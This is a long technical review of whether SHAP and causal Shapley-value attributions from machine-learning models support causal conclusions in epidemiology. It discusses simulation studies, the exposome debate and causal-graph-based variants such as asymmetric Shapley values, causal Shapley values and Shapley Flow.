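- None of the other features is a mediator, and adjusting for them doesn't create an association through a collider.
- The exposure comes before the disease.
- Every combination of the exposure and the other features can occur (*positivity*), and the model predicts the correct average outcome for each one.
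- People who changed their exposure would have the same outcomes as similar people who already have the new exposure (*consistency*).
- The model adds the contribution of the exposure to that of the other features, without interactions.

The first five conditions apply generally to estimating an effect from observational data. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, 2026) gives a similar list for regression coefficients, and Arnold and colleagues set the same requirements for confounders, mediators and colliders. The sixth condition comes from the Shapley formula.

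If the first five conditions hold, the marginal expectation with only the exposure known is the average outcome the population would have if everyone had that exposure. Epidemiologists call this calculation *standardisation*. In the aspirin example, including the doctors' assessment in the model gives standardised risks of 9% with aspirin and 12% without it, which are correct.

The SHAP contrast can still be wrong because aspirin helps high-risk people more. The next table compares a person who takes aspirin with a similar person who doesn't.

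| Person | Real effect of aspirin | Marginal SHAP contrast | Conditional SHAP contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | −5 points | −4 points | +0.2 points |
| Low risk | −1 point | −2 points | +2.2 points |
| Population average | −3 points | −3 points | +1.2 points |

With two features, the marginal contrast for a person is halfway between the effect for people like them and the average effect for the population. These contrasts average to the correct population effect here, but individually they understate the benefit for high-risk people and overstate it for low-risk people. The conditional rule makes aspirin look harmful even though the confounder is in the model, because taking aspirin suggests that a person is at high risk. Path-dependent values from a single tree match either the marginal or the conditional result, depending on which feature the tree splits on first.

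An analyst who has met the first five conditions can subtract one standardised risk from the other to get −3 points. This doesn't require the Shapley formula, which can make the estimate for an individual worse.

Random assignment removes confounding. Raskutti and colleagues prove that with random assignment, consistency and positivity, an exposure has no association with the outcome if and only if it has no effect. This result applies to the simple comparison between groups but, as the exercise trial showed, not to SHAP values from a model that includes a mediator.

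Consistency can fail even if the statistical analysis is perfect. Inactivity has many causes, and people might benefit differently from becoming active through a gym voucher, a physically demanding job or recovery from an illness that kept them in bed. For some features, it is hard to say what the intervention would be. Westreich and Greenland point out that the direct effect of age in their model requires holding a person's smoking and HIV status constant as they age, which nobody could guarantee.

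### Using attributions to find hypotheses

Many researchers make no causal claim and use SHAP only to decide what to study next. The best case for this comes from research on the *exposome*, all the environmental exposures a person has over a lifetime. In *Prof. Roel Vermeulen* (European Science-Media Hub, 2025), Vermeulen argues that established methods are too slow and too narrow, and that broad searches can reveal connections nobody would have thought to test. *Defining Interpretability in Machine Learning for Epidemiology* (Bellavia, 2025) describes a search for links between more than 1,000 medicines and the nerve disease ALS, with 501 patients. Requiring a complete causal graph before starting such a search would be unreasonable.

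Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo support exploratory studies of poorly understood problems, such as severe COVID-19 early in the pandemic. They ask researchers to have enough data for the model and to describe the results as associations. A pattern that persists across different analyses may justify a study designed to estimate an effect. They see much less value in showing again that age, body mass index and inactivity are associated with diabetes.

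This is a good defence of exploration, but it doesn't mean that SHAP is a good filter. In the inactivity example, a marginal SHAP ranking would discard the root cause and keep its consequence. An exposome study that includes blood pressure and cholesterol could discard diet, noise or air pollution in the same way. In *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, SHAP performed well on simple simulated patterns of exposure but increasingly picked the wrong variables as the patterns became more complex. Researchers looking for causes should at least repeat the search without features likely to be mediators.

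Researchers need to treat SHAP results as hypotheses when choosing interventions. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* states that a high mean absolute SHAP value does not imply causality. The system it describes nevertheless matches modifiable features in the ranking, such as walking speed, to interventions from existing guidelines. Those guidelines may have good evidence behind them, but if early brain disease slows people down, walking speed could rank high without being a useful target. The SHAP ranking is therefore a poor reason to choose one intervention over another.

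### The debate about the exposome

A 2025 commentary by Ponzano, Rotem and Bellavia divides the interpretation of machine learning in exposome research into three parts: how the model behaves, which relationships are causal, and whether anyone can act on them. SHAP helps with the first part. Vineis (2025) largely agreed with the commentary in a reply, *Causality and exposome*.

Bellavia gives the example of an imaginary search for the causes of heart disease, in which the model ranks obesity first, followed by local house prices, fine-particle air pollution and socioeconomic status. This ranking doesn't establish that obesity matters most. If pollution contributes to obesity, obesity is a mediator, and including it in the model can hide part of the harm from pollution. Vineis makes the same argument with ultra-processed food in place of pollution, and adds that socioeconomic status affects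 both what people eat and how likely they are to become obese.

Bellavia recommends drawing a causal graph of the main groups of variables, fitting a separate model to each group, and using methods designed for mediators. Researchers would also choose the features by hand, with possible interventions in mind. This advice is practical, but separate models can bring back confounding if a variable in one group affects both the disease and an exposure in another group.

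The main disagreement is about social conditions. Vineis quotes the commentary as calling socioeconomic status and race vague constructs that are "generally non-modifiable". The commentary's solution is to break them down into parts where intervention might be possible. Vineis replies that structural racism, rather than race, is the thing to act on, and that socioeconomic status seems vague because epidemiologists measure it crudely. Governments can change incomes, housing and schooling.

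Vineis also objects to the habit of treating socioeconomic status only as a confounder, because whether researchers treat it as a cause or as background reflects their values. This criticism applies strongly to SHAP rankings. Poverty can harm health through diet, smoking, housing and blood pressure, so if a model includes all of these, SHAP may attribute very little to income. Anyone who read that as a causal result would wrongly conclude that poverty hardly matters, because SHAP has attributed poverty's effects to the other features.

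### Starting with a causal graph

Researchers have better grounds for interpreting Shapley values causally when they use a causal graph to choose the features. Schwartz, Steele and colleagues did this in *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments* (2022), using 9,504 records from a clinic that analyses how patients walk. Their graph has 23 main causal paths connecting 10 groups of variables, including muscle and bone problems, walking mechanics and energy use.

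They used the graph to find the right set of adjustments for each variable whose effect they wanted to estimate, and they cite the Table 2 fallacy as the reason for choosing each set separately. They then fitted Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up many small trees, and reported Shapley values as "causal effect magnitudes".

This avoids the main errors in an ordinary SHAP ranking, because the researchers state their causal assumptions and don't use one set of adjustments for every variable. The graph also implies that some variables should be unrelated once others are held fixed, and researchers can check this against the data. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that passing such checks doesn't prove the graph is right. For example, a patient's exact medical condition is unmeasured and the recorded diagnosis is only a rough substitute, so some confounding may remain.

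Using separate adjustments for each risk factor also means that the SHAP values no longer divide up a single prediction. For example, an inactive person with a blood pressure of 130 might have a log hazard 0.1 above average. A model without blood pressure gives inactivity a SHAP value of 0.1, which is appropriate for estimating its total effect. A model with blood pressure gives blood pressure a marginal value of 0.1, which is appropriate for estimating its effect. These values add up to 0.2, twice the amount to explain, because the effect of inactivity passes through blood pressure and is counted twice. Total effects overlap whenever one cause acts through another, so they can't generally be shares of one total.

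### Whether predicting interventions needs causal knowledge

Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, question whether epidemiologists should insist on causal reasoning. The usual argument for it is that a barometer can forecast a storm, but moving its needle won't change the weather. Without knowing causes, researchers can't tell which of their variables affect an outcome and which only predict it. Arnold and colleagues accordingly call it "futile at best" to look for causal meaning in models built without an explicit causal framework.

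Broadbent and Grote, who mainly have neural networks in mind, consider four reasons for requiring machine learning to follow the rules of causal inference:

- **Definition.** If a causal claim is simply a claim about what an intervention would do, a model that predicts interventions correctly has made causal claims, however it arrived at them. The definition doesn't dictate a method.
- **Metaphysics.** Some philosophers think that causes underlie all the patterns in data, but others disagree, and science shouldn't have to wait for them to settle the matter.
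- **Knowledge.** Predictions may seem unjustified without causal reasoning. But people rely on many things they don't fully understand, such as anaesthesia, because these have a good track record.
- **Practicality.** Looking for causes may usually be the best way to find interventions. That is a reason to do it often, but not to forbid other approaches.

They conclude that researchers should "proceed with caution", but they also see a possible benefit in not requiring a causal graph. A causal graph makes researchers define their variables in advance, and existing concepts may be poor ones. "Obesity", for example, might cover several different conditions. A model could recommend an odd mixture of food prices, exercise and television programmes that reduced obesity in one region, although nobody could explain why. They add that an acyclic graph, in which no chain of arrows leads back to its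 starting point, can't represent obesity and inactivity each making the other worse.

The last objection is weaker than it looks, because researchers can use separate variables for different times. Schwartz and colleagues' graph describes a single moment. If a tight hamstring changes how a patient walks, and this later tightens the hamstring further, the later change belongs in the graph for the next moment. Using separate variables in this way requires repeated measurements, which many studies don't have.

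The case against a ban is more convincing. A model might correctly predict the result of an intervention without anyone having drawn a causal graph, and it would be foolish to ignore a model that kept doing so. But the reversed-arrow example shows a limit that no algorithm can overcome. Two populations produce identical data, but exercise prevents disease in only one. A model trained only on those data must predict the same effect of exercise in both, so it will be wrong about at least one. The missing information has to come from causal assumptions or the results of interventions.

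A model's track record would have to show what happened when people acted on its predictions. Broadbent and Grote discuss a model that would have prompted doctors to check 2.7% of hospital cases for kidney injury. Accurate warnings would show that the model can forecast kidney injury, but only a comparison of patients treated with and without the warnings would show that acting on them helps.

Their argument also supports SHAP less than it supports machine learning in general. They hope algorithms will discover new concepts and unfamiliar interventions, but SHAP divides a prediction among variables the researchers already chose.

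## Simulations in which the causes are known

Researchers can't check a SHAP ranking from a real cohort against the true causes of a disease, because nobody knows them all. In a simulation, they choose the causes themselves and can see whether the SHAP values match. The SHAP values for boosted trees did match in the simulation with age and body mass index described earlier, but the outcome there depended on just two features, both in the data. Later simulations included events that matter only in a certain order, features that affect each other, and causes missing from the data.

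### Childhood adversity

In *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, Coupland and colleagues (2025) simulated 100,000 children from birth to their 16th birthday, using parameters from a Danish cohort. Each child had three fixed features (the mother's age, parental diabetes and parental ethnicity) and yearly counts of three kinds of adversity, labelled Loss, SES (socioeconomic status) and Dynamic (family dynamics). Twelve rules determined who developed a disease.

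The researchers trained six models on each rule: logistic regression, XGBoost and four neural networks designed for data collected over time. In the training data, they switched 10% of the positive outcomes to negative and the same number of negative outcomes to positive. They left the test data unchanged, so a model that had learned the rule could score 100%.

The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, which are high when a model flags most of the affected children (recall) and few healthy ones (precision). Random guessing would score about the same as the percentage of children affected.

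| Rule | A child develops the disease after | Affected | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | a Loss event in the first two years | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Period 2 | two Loss events in the first five years | 2.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Period 3 | Loss events with a weighted total above 1 | 1.7% | 89% | 99% | 95–100% |
| Repeats 1 | four Dynamic events in a row | 1.4% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
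| Repeats 2 | two runs of two years with Dynamic events | 1.3% | 31% | 100% | 97–99% |
| Repeats 3 | two years in a row with both Loss and SES events | 1.8% | 37% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Order 1 | a Dynamic event before the first Loss event | 5.7% | 45% | 98% | 99–100% |
| Order 2 | two Dynamic events before the first Loss event | 2.0% | 25% | 91% | 98–100% |
| Order 3 | the same as Order 1, but with no SES events | 1.8% | 17% | 94% | 99–100% |
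| Timing 1 | Loss and SES events in the same year | 3.1% | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Timing 2 | Loss and SES events within a year of each other, twice | 1.1% | 21% | 99% | 75–100% |
| Timing 3 | Loss and SES events within four years of each other, twice | 2.5% | 45% | 98% | 60–100% |

The abstract overstates the results when it says neural networks detected relationships that tree-based methods cannot. XGBoost scored at least 98% on nine of the twelve rules and beat all four networks on Repeats 2.

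SHAP worked well for Period 3. Under this rule, a Loss event counts as 1 in the first two years of life, 0.5 at ages 2 to 4, 0.2 at ages 5 to 11 and 0.1 after that. The plots showed that Loss was the only influential feature and that its SHAP values shrank with age. An analyst could correctly conclude that early losses do the most harm. The threshold would be harder to spot. A loss in infancy causes the disease only when combined with at least one more loss, at any age.

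For Order 1, plots of the whole population showed that Dynamic and Loss events influenced predictions in most of the models, but did not show that the order of the events mattered. Plots for individual children were more informative. In a child who had a Loss event but stayed healthy, the earlier years without a Dynamic event had negative SHAP values.

This approach failed for Order 3. XGBoost and one network, ResNet, correctly gave SES events negative values, but several other models gave them values near zero. In a child who developed the disease, the network InceptionTime gave every Dynamic event a negative value, although the disease can't occur without a Dynamic event. XGBoost gave some Dynamic events positive values and others negative, although only the first matters.

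Some of XGBoost's values are partly justified, because even a model that had learned the rule exactly would give later Dynamic events some credit. The Shapley formula includes cases in which the first Dynamic event is unknown, and in those cases a later one raises the expected risk. But such a model could not give a Dynamic event a negative marginal SHAP value, because an extra Dynamic event can only bring the first one forward or leave it where it was, and neither lowers the risk under this rule. The negative values must therefore come from errors in the model or from a path-dependent average, which can mix in the association between Dynamic and SES events.

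InceptionTime scored 99.98% on the test data for Order 3, so its predictions for children with realistic histories were almost perfect. But SHAP also runs the model on mixtures of different children's histories, and a high test score does not guarantee sensible output on those. SHAP values for neural networks are also usually approximations, so InceptionTime's failure is weaker evidence against Tree SHAP than XGBoost's failure is.

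Hidden confounding can't explain any of these results, because the data contained every cause of the disease. Coupland and colleagues compared the plots with the rules by eye and used pairs of children as examples, so the study shows that SHAP can fail on an accurate model but not how often.

### Diet, sex and mortality

In *Interaction Analysis Based on Shapley Values and Extreme Gradient Boosting*, Orsini, Moore and Wolk (2022) measured error rates for the narrower question of whether SHAP could show that a healthy diet protects women more than men. They based the simulation on two Swedish cohorts with 47,770 participants aged 45 to 83, of whom 21,978 died over 20 years.

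In the simulated cohorts, a healthy diet multiplied men's odds of death by 0.75 and women's by 0.70, 0.65 or 0.60, depending on the scenario. The researchers generated 1,000 cohorts for each scenario. They analysed each cohort with a logistic regression that included a term for the interaction between diet and sex, and with XGBoost, which had to learn the interaction from the data.

To get an odds ratio from SHAP, they averaged diet's SHAP values, in log odds, separately for women with and without a healthy diet. They converted the difference between the two averages to an odds ratio, then did the same for men.

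| Women's true odds ratio | Regression's interaction test was significant | Regression found the right direction | SHAP found the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 28% | 93% | 86% |
| 0.65 | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first set of percentages, which the abstract gives as the sensitivity for detecting an interaction, comes from the regression, though a reader could easily attribute it to SHAP. The researchers had no significance test for the SHAP values. SHAP's error rate is instead the share of cohorts in which it pointed to the wrong sex, which was 14% for the smallest interaction and 1% for the middle one. This is a good result for a method that was not given the interaction in advance. However, every simulated cohort contained an interaction, so the study can't show how often SHAP would suggest one that doesn't exist.

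Orsini and colleagues also noticed that SHAP made the difference between the sexes look smaller than it was. The Shapley formula can account for this. As in the aspirin example in the previous section, the marginal SHAP contrast is halfway between the effect in a person's own group and the average effect in the population, which halves the gap between women and men on the log-odds scale. If the true odds ratios are 0.75 for men and 0.60 for women, SHAP would give about 0.71 and 0.64, even with a perfect model and a larger cohort.

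The same pattern appears in the real cohorts. Regression gave an odds ratio of 0.75 for men (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.80) and 0.70 for women (0.65 to 0.75), with a P value of 0.156 for the interaction. SHAP gave 0.74 for men and 0.72 for women. If the regression is right, the halving alone would change its odds ratios to 0.74 and 0.71, so the narrower gap is not evidence that the sexes differ less than the regression suggests. XGBoost was also less accurate than the regression here, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.80.

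### Features that affect each other

Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, compared two simulated datasets, each with 10,000 cases, eight features and an outcome Y. In the first, the features were independent and had equal effects on Y. Vowels found them equally important in linear regression, a random forest and a neural network, using either SHAP or another measure.

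In the second dataset, each variable below also had some random noise:

K = A, X = C − 2A, D = −2X, F = 3X, G = D, Y = 2K − D, H = 0.5Y

The total effects in this table follow from the equations, and the correlations come from the paper.

| Feature | Relation to Y | Effect on Y of adding 1 | Correlation with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | direct cause | −1 | −0.94 |
| K | direct cause | +2 | −0.59 |
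| X | cause, through D | +2 | 0.92 |
| C | cause, through X and D | +2 | 0.76 |
| A | cause, through K and X | −2 | −0.60 |
| F | effect of X | 0 | 0.91 |
| G | effect of D | 0 | −0.93 |
| H | effect of Y | 0 | 1.00 |

K correlates negatively with Y even though raising K raises Y. A confounds the relationship because it raises K but also lowers X, which has the larger influence on Y.

The random forest's SHAP values were almost entirely on H, which has no effect on Y. The neural network's SHAP values were mainly on K, D and H, much like the regression coefficients. X had almost no importance in any of the three models, because its effect passes through D. Vowels doubts that K deserves its high rank in the neural network, but K is a direct cause with a coefficient of 2.

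Vowels then removed H. The regression and the neural network now relied most on K and D, the two direct causes, while the forest relied most on C and D. X became important to the regression and the neural network only after Vowels had removed D as well. The forest's variable importances still followed no obvious pattern, and Vowels concludes that forests respond to causal structure less predictably than neural networks do.

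The equations help explain the forest's behaviour. H alone predicts Y with a typical error of 0.2, and so do K and D together. A forest that picks one split at a time will naturally favour H. When H is left out, C − D/2 still accounts for about 97% of the variation in Y, compared with 99% for K and D. C is also more strongly correlated with Y than K is, which may be why the trees split on it. The SHAP values probably described the forest accurately, and the forest predicted well without using all the direct causes.

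Measuring every feature before anyone falls ill would rule out features like H but would not solve the problem with X, because a mediator also comes before the disease. For early, exploratory work, Vowels recommends measuring the association between the outcome and each feature separately, or using algorithms designed to infer the causal graph from the data. The first approach would stop researchers from dismissing X, but it would also leave F, G and H on the list of candidates, because all eight features are associated with Y.

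### Customer renewals and double machine learning

The documentation for the SHAP software includes a warning about causal readings, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and two others. They simulated 10,000 customers and trained XGBoost on eight features to predict who would renew a subscription. They left two variables out of the data: how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs they ran into.

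| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | positive | positive | It is unrelated to the other features and to the hidden variables. |
| Sales calls | positive | positive, but too small | Part of the effect passes through another feature, interactions with the customer. |
| Advertising | none | positive | Usage and recent upgrades affect both advertising and renewal. |
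| Discount | small, positive | negative | Sales staff give bigger discounts to customers who need the product less. |
| Bugs reported | none | positive | Customers who need the product report more bugs and renew more often. |

The top three features in the SHAP bar chart were discount, advertising and bugs reported. A manager who used the chart to decide what to change would have been wrong about all three. The discount is analogous to aspirin in the Tehran cohort.

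The mistake about advertising differs from the other two because the data contain everything needed to correct it. Once usage and upgrades are known, advertising adds no information about renewal, so a perfect model would ignore it. XGBoost used it because it summarises both of them in one number, and the training method favours simple models. To correct the mistake, Dillon and colleagues used *double machine learning*, which estimates the effect of one exposure in three steps:

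1. Train a model to predict the exposure from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and fit a line to see whether the leftover exposure predicts the leftover outcome.

If T is the exposure, Y the outcome, and T̂ and Ŷ the two predictions, the slope of the line is

θ = Σ (T − T̂)(Y − Ŷ) / Σ (T − T̂)²

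In the high-risk half of the population in the earlier aspirin example, 80% take aspirin and 16% of that half fall ill. Aspirin users have a leftover exposure of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a leftover risk of 15% − 16% = −1 percentage point. Non-users have a leftover exposure of −0.8 and a leftover risk of +4 points. The slope between the two groups is −5 points. The same calculation gives −1 point for the low-risk half. The two halves get equal weight because their leftover exposure varies by the same amount, so the overall estimate is −3 points, which is the true average effect.

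The method correctly found no evidence that advertising had an effect (P = 0.85). It could do this because the simulation set part of the advertising budget by multiplying each customer's usage by a random number between 0.90 and 0.99. If usage and upgrades had determined the budget exactly, there would have been no variation in advertising left to analyse after accounting for them.

Double machine learning wrongly estimated that the discount had a large negative effect, because it can't remove the influence of a need that nobody measured. In such cases, Dillon and colleagues recommend a randomised experiment or a design that uses accidental randomness, such as a comparison of people just above and just below a cut-off for treatment.

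For sales calls, the researchers instead trained a model on that feature alone, and its SHAP values were closer to the true effect. Double machine learning would not have helped if they had included the interactions variable as a confounder, because it would have removed the same part of the effect.

Analysts often don't know whether a related feature is a confounder or a mediator. Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to adjust for the feature, because adjusting for a mediator only hides or splits a real effect, while failing to adjust for a confounder can create a false one. Their advice doesn't cover colliders. Adjusting for a collider can also create a false effect, as in Martin and Haufe's breakfast example.

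### A simulated drug trial

SHAP can come close to the true effects when researchers choose the features with a causal graph. In *Machine Learning for Exposure-Response Analysis*, Harun, Yang and colleagues (2023) simulated a two-stage trial with 2,000 patients. The simulation assigned the drug at random, but a confounder affected both a patient's exposure to it and their recovery.

The researchers trained XGBoost with the confounder included and compared the SHAP values for drug exposure with the true curve. The two were close except in some ranges of exposure. To estimate how first-stage exposure affected the final outcome, they left out the patients' results at the end of that stage, because including them would have hidden part of the effect. The SHAP values were again close to the truth, except at very low and very high exposures.

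Harun and colleagues also showed that overfitting can bias SHAP values, a problem unrelated to causation. With its default settings, XGBoost separated the recovered patients from the others perfectly in the training data, for an AUC of 1.0. Predictions based on every patient's true probability of recovery would have reached only 0.84. The SHAP values for the training patients were biased towards their actual outcomes. Tuning the model largely removed this bias, but the researchers still recommend calculating SHAP values only for people whose data were not used to train the model.

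### Separating the sources of error

These simulations went wrong in three places, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Source | Examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal structure of the data | negative values for discounts; almost no credit for X; high credit for H | measure the missing cause, change the set of features, or run an experiment |
| Fitted model | credit for advertising; the forest's choice of C over K; bias in the training data of the drug trial | tune the model, collect more data, or compare several models |
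| Attribution rule | the halved difference between women and men; credit for later Dynamic events | compare the model's predictions directly |

The negative values for Dynamic events could belong in either of the last two rows. The table also doesn't show how common each problem is. The customer example and Vowels's second dataset each come from a single set of equations written to illustrate a danger. Only the Swedish study repeated its simulation enough times to give error rates, and it included no hidden causes.

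*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* isolates the second source. Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, the correlations between them, and the number of curved relationships and interactions. For each dataset, they chose the most accurate of several types of model, including boosted trees, and compared its SHAP ranking of the features with the ranking SHAP produces for the true formula. Both rankings use the same attribution rule, so any disagreement comes from the fitted model.

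The rankings agreed well on average, but in the worst datasets their correlation fell to about 0.5, mainly because features were correlated with each other. Higher model accuracy improved agreement but did not guarantee it. In one dataset, ten models had accuracies within three percentage points of each other, yet a feature that ranked first in one of them ranked 11th out of 20 in another.

Wang and colleagues suggest training several equally accurate models and checking whether their SHAP rankings agree, which doesn't require knowing the true ranking. Across the 81 datasets, this agreement had a correlation of 0.79 with how well the ranking matched the true one, while agreement between the models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.09. A cohort study could easily run this check, but the check can't reveal a hidden cause. Any accurate model of the customer data would associate bigger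 discounts with fewer renewals, so the models could agree and all be misleading about what a discount does.

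## Shapley values that use a causal graph

Researchers who know which features affect which can build this knowledge into the Shapley calculation. The resulting attributions can give credit to a root cause such as inactivity, which gets no credit under marginal SHAP if it acts only through other features. These attributions sometimes match a total effect, but a correct graph of the features does not guarantee this.

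### Revealing causes before effects

The ordinary Shapley formula averages over every order in which the features can be revealed, including orders in which an effect comes before its cause. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Feige and Rowat let the analyst choose the weight w(π) of each order π:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(Bᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Bᵢ) ]

Bᵢ is the set of features that come before feature i in the order π, the weights add up to 1, and the value function v is the conditional expectation. To credit root causes, an analyst gives no weight to orders in which a feature comes before one of its known causes, and equal weight to the rest. Reversing this rule favours immediate causes.

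In the earlier inactivity example, the model uses only blood pressure, which inactivity raises from an average of 120 to 130 mmHg. The only permitted order puts inactivity first. For an inactive person with a pressure of 130, revealing inactivity raises the expected log hazard from 2.5 to 2.6, which already equals the model's prediction. Inactivity therefore gets an asymmetric value of 0.1, and blood pressure gets 0. For an active person with a pressure of 120, inactivity gets −0.1. The difference between the two inactivity values, 0.2, is the total effect of inactivity.

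The analyst doesn't need a complete graph. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and required only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. It received roughly 3% of the model's accuracy.

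This approach gives up symmetry. Van Batenburg's counterexample to the uniqueness theorem, which always reveals fever before cough, is a set of asymmetric Shapley values. In Model A, drawing an arrow from fever to cough gives cough twice the credit of fever, even if fever has no effect on cough.

### Setting a feature instead of observing it

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the ordinary Shapley formula, including all the orders, and change only the value function:

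v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Janzing and colleagues used do-notation for setting some of a model's inputs, which leaves the others unchanged. Causal Shapley values use the same notation for intervening on the real-world features, so making people inactive also raises their blood pressure. The causal graph determines which other features change.

For the inactive person, setting inactivity first raises the expected log hazard by 0.1. If blood pressure is set first, inactivity can't change the prediction. Inactivity's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.05, and the value for an active person is −0.05. The difference between the two people is 0.1, half the total effect, because half the orders fix blood pressure before inactivity can act through it.

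The conditional rule also gives 0.05, since nothing confounds inactivity and blood pressure in this example. The rules give different values if the same data have another causal explanation. The table shows the value of inactivity for the same person under three graphs.

| Rule | Inactivity raises pressure | High pressure causes inactivity | A hidden factor causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
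| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Causal | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Total effect of inactivity | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the causal rule gives credit to inactivity when it has an effect and none when it doesn't. The asymmetric rule fails in the last column because neither feature causes the other, so it permits both orders and treats the correlation as informative. Heskes and colleagues point out that an analyst can combine the two ideas by using the interventional value function with restricted orders.

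Their method also separates direct from indirect contributions. When feature i joins a set S, and X_R stands for the remaining features, the change in v is the sum of two parts:

- Direct: E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) ] − E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]
- Indirect: E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S, Xᵢ = xᵢ) ] − E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The direct part measures how the prediction changes when the person's value is entered into the model and the other features are left as they were. The indirect part measures the further change when the other features shift in response to that value. The 0.05 for inactivity is entirely indirect, and the 0.05 for blood pressure is entirely direct.

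Heskes and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees that predicted bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. from the season, the weather and the long-term trend. They compared a day in October with one in December, both at about 13°C and with similar predictions. Marginal values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, although 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, and causal values divided it between season and temperature. The same contrast would arise for two people with a blood pressure of 130, one active and one inactive. The marginal rule gives blood pressure 0.1 for both people. For the active person, the causal rule gives −0.05 to inactivity and 0.15 to blood pressure, because 130 is unusually high for someone active.

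Heskes and colleagues consider the balanced explanation the most natural, but they had no correct answer to compare it with and call for studies with users. The calculation is also harder than Tree SHAP's because it has to sample the features that respond to each intervention. Heskes and colleagues assumed the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which suits yes-or-no health data poorly.

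The software described in *shapr* (2025) calculates asymmetric and causal Shapley values. The user puts the features in groups ordered from causes to effects. For causal values, the user must also state whether the features in each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another.

### When the agreement breaks

The asymmetric contrast matched the total effect because the example has one root cause, one mediator and no hidden confounding. Suppose smoking is also in the model, half of both active and inactive people smoke, and inactivity adds 0.3 to the log hazard of smokers and 0.1 to that of non-smokers. If the graph has no arrow between smoking and inactivity, either can come first in the ordering. A smoker's contrast for inactivity is then 0.25, halfway between the effect of 0.3 in smokers and the population average of 0.2. A measured confounder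 causes a similar problem unless the analyst places it before the exposure.

Causal Shapley values also depend on the number of mediators. If inactivity raises blood pressure only by increasing body weight, and the researchers add body weight as a feature, inactivity gets credit only when it comes before both body weight and blood pressure. That happens in a third of the orders, so its contrast falls from 0.1 to 0.067. The total effect and the asymmetric contrast are both still 0.2.

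Neither method corrects for hidden confounding between a feature and the disease. If the dataset in the earlier aspirin example omits the doctors' assessment of risk, the asymmetric and causal values of aspirin in users are both +2.7 percentage points, the same as its misleading SHAP value. The do-operator changes how the features respond to each other, but it doesn't change the model f, which has learned a confounded association.

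### Social conditions and COVID-19

Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Causal connections between socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19 in the USA*, applied causal Shapley values to data from US counties. They trained boosted trees to predict confirmed case rates from 13 features, including population density, income, commuting time and the share of non-white residents. They analysed three regions and two periods, February to July 2020 and July 2020 to January 2021.

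In the East Coast states, the share of non-white residents had by far the largest mean absolute Shapley value in the first period. Commuting time and population density came next, in an order that depended on the graph. The values for the East Coast and the South were much smaller in the second period, when the disease had spread more evenly.

Banerjee and colleagues admit that choosing a causal ordering is subjective, so they tried several. They also shuffled the groups of features in their main ordering 20 times. The three leading features kept similar ranks, while the ranks of the weaker ones varied widely. This check would be useful in other studies, but it tests only the order of the features. They also report that allowing for confounding made no difference, but this covers only confounding among features in the same group. A hidden factor that affects both a feature and the case rate,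 such as access to testing, could still distort the results.

Some of the arrows are also doubtful. In two of the three main orderings, a larger share of older people "causes" a smaller share of non-white residents, because older Americans are less likely to be non-white. This association describes who lives in a county, and it's unclear what intervention the arrow could represent.

Banerjee and colleagues also checked their results against a conventional regression with four of the features and found reasonable agreement. But the two methods disagree about the West Coast. The researchers conclude from the Shapley values that population density had no causal connection with the spread there, while the regression coefficient for density is clearly positive in both periods. Where the methods agree, a confounder missing from both could have biased both results in the same way.

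### Giving credit to the arrows

Dividing credit among features forces a choice between crediting a cause and crediting its mediator. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this choice by giving credit to the arrows of the graph. The method compares the explained person with a background person and passes the explained person's values along the arrows one at a time. Whenever a new value reaches the prediction and changes it, every arrow on the path gets credit for the change. Each arrow's final credit is an average over the possible orders of a depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before starting another.

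Suppose the explained person is inactive with a blood pressure of 140, and the background person is active with a blood pressure of 120. Their log hazards differ by 0.4. The arrow from inactivity to blood pressure gets 0.2, the arrow from all its other causes gets 0.2, and the arrow from blood pressure to the prediction gets 0.4. The credit entering blood pressure equals the credit leaving it, so the overlapping total effects of inactivity and blood pressure can appear on successive arrows without double counting.

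Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies adapted versions of the Shapley axioms and a new one, *boundary consistency*. This axiom requires an arrow in the causal graph to get the same credit wherever the analyst places the boundary between the causes to be explained and the system that turns them into a prediction. Marginal SHAP corresponds to a boundary just before the model, and asymmetric values to one just after the root causes.

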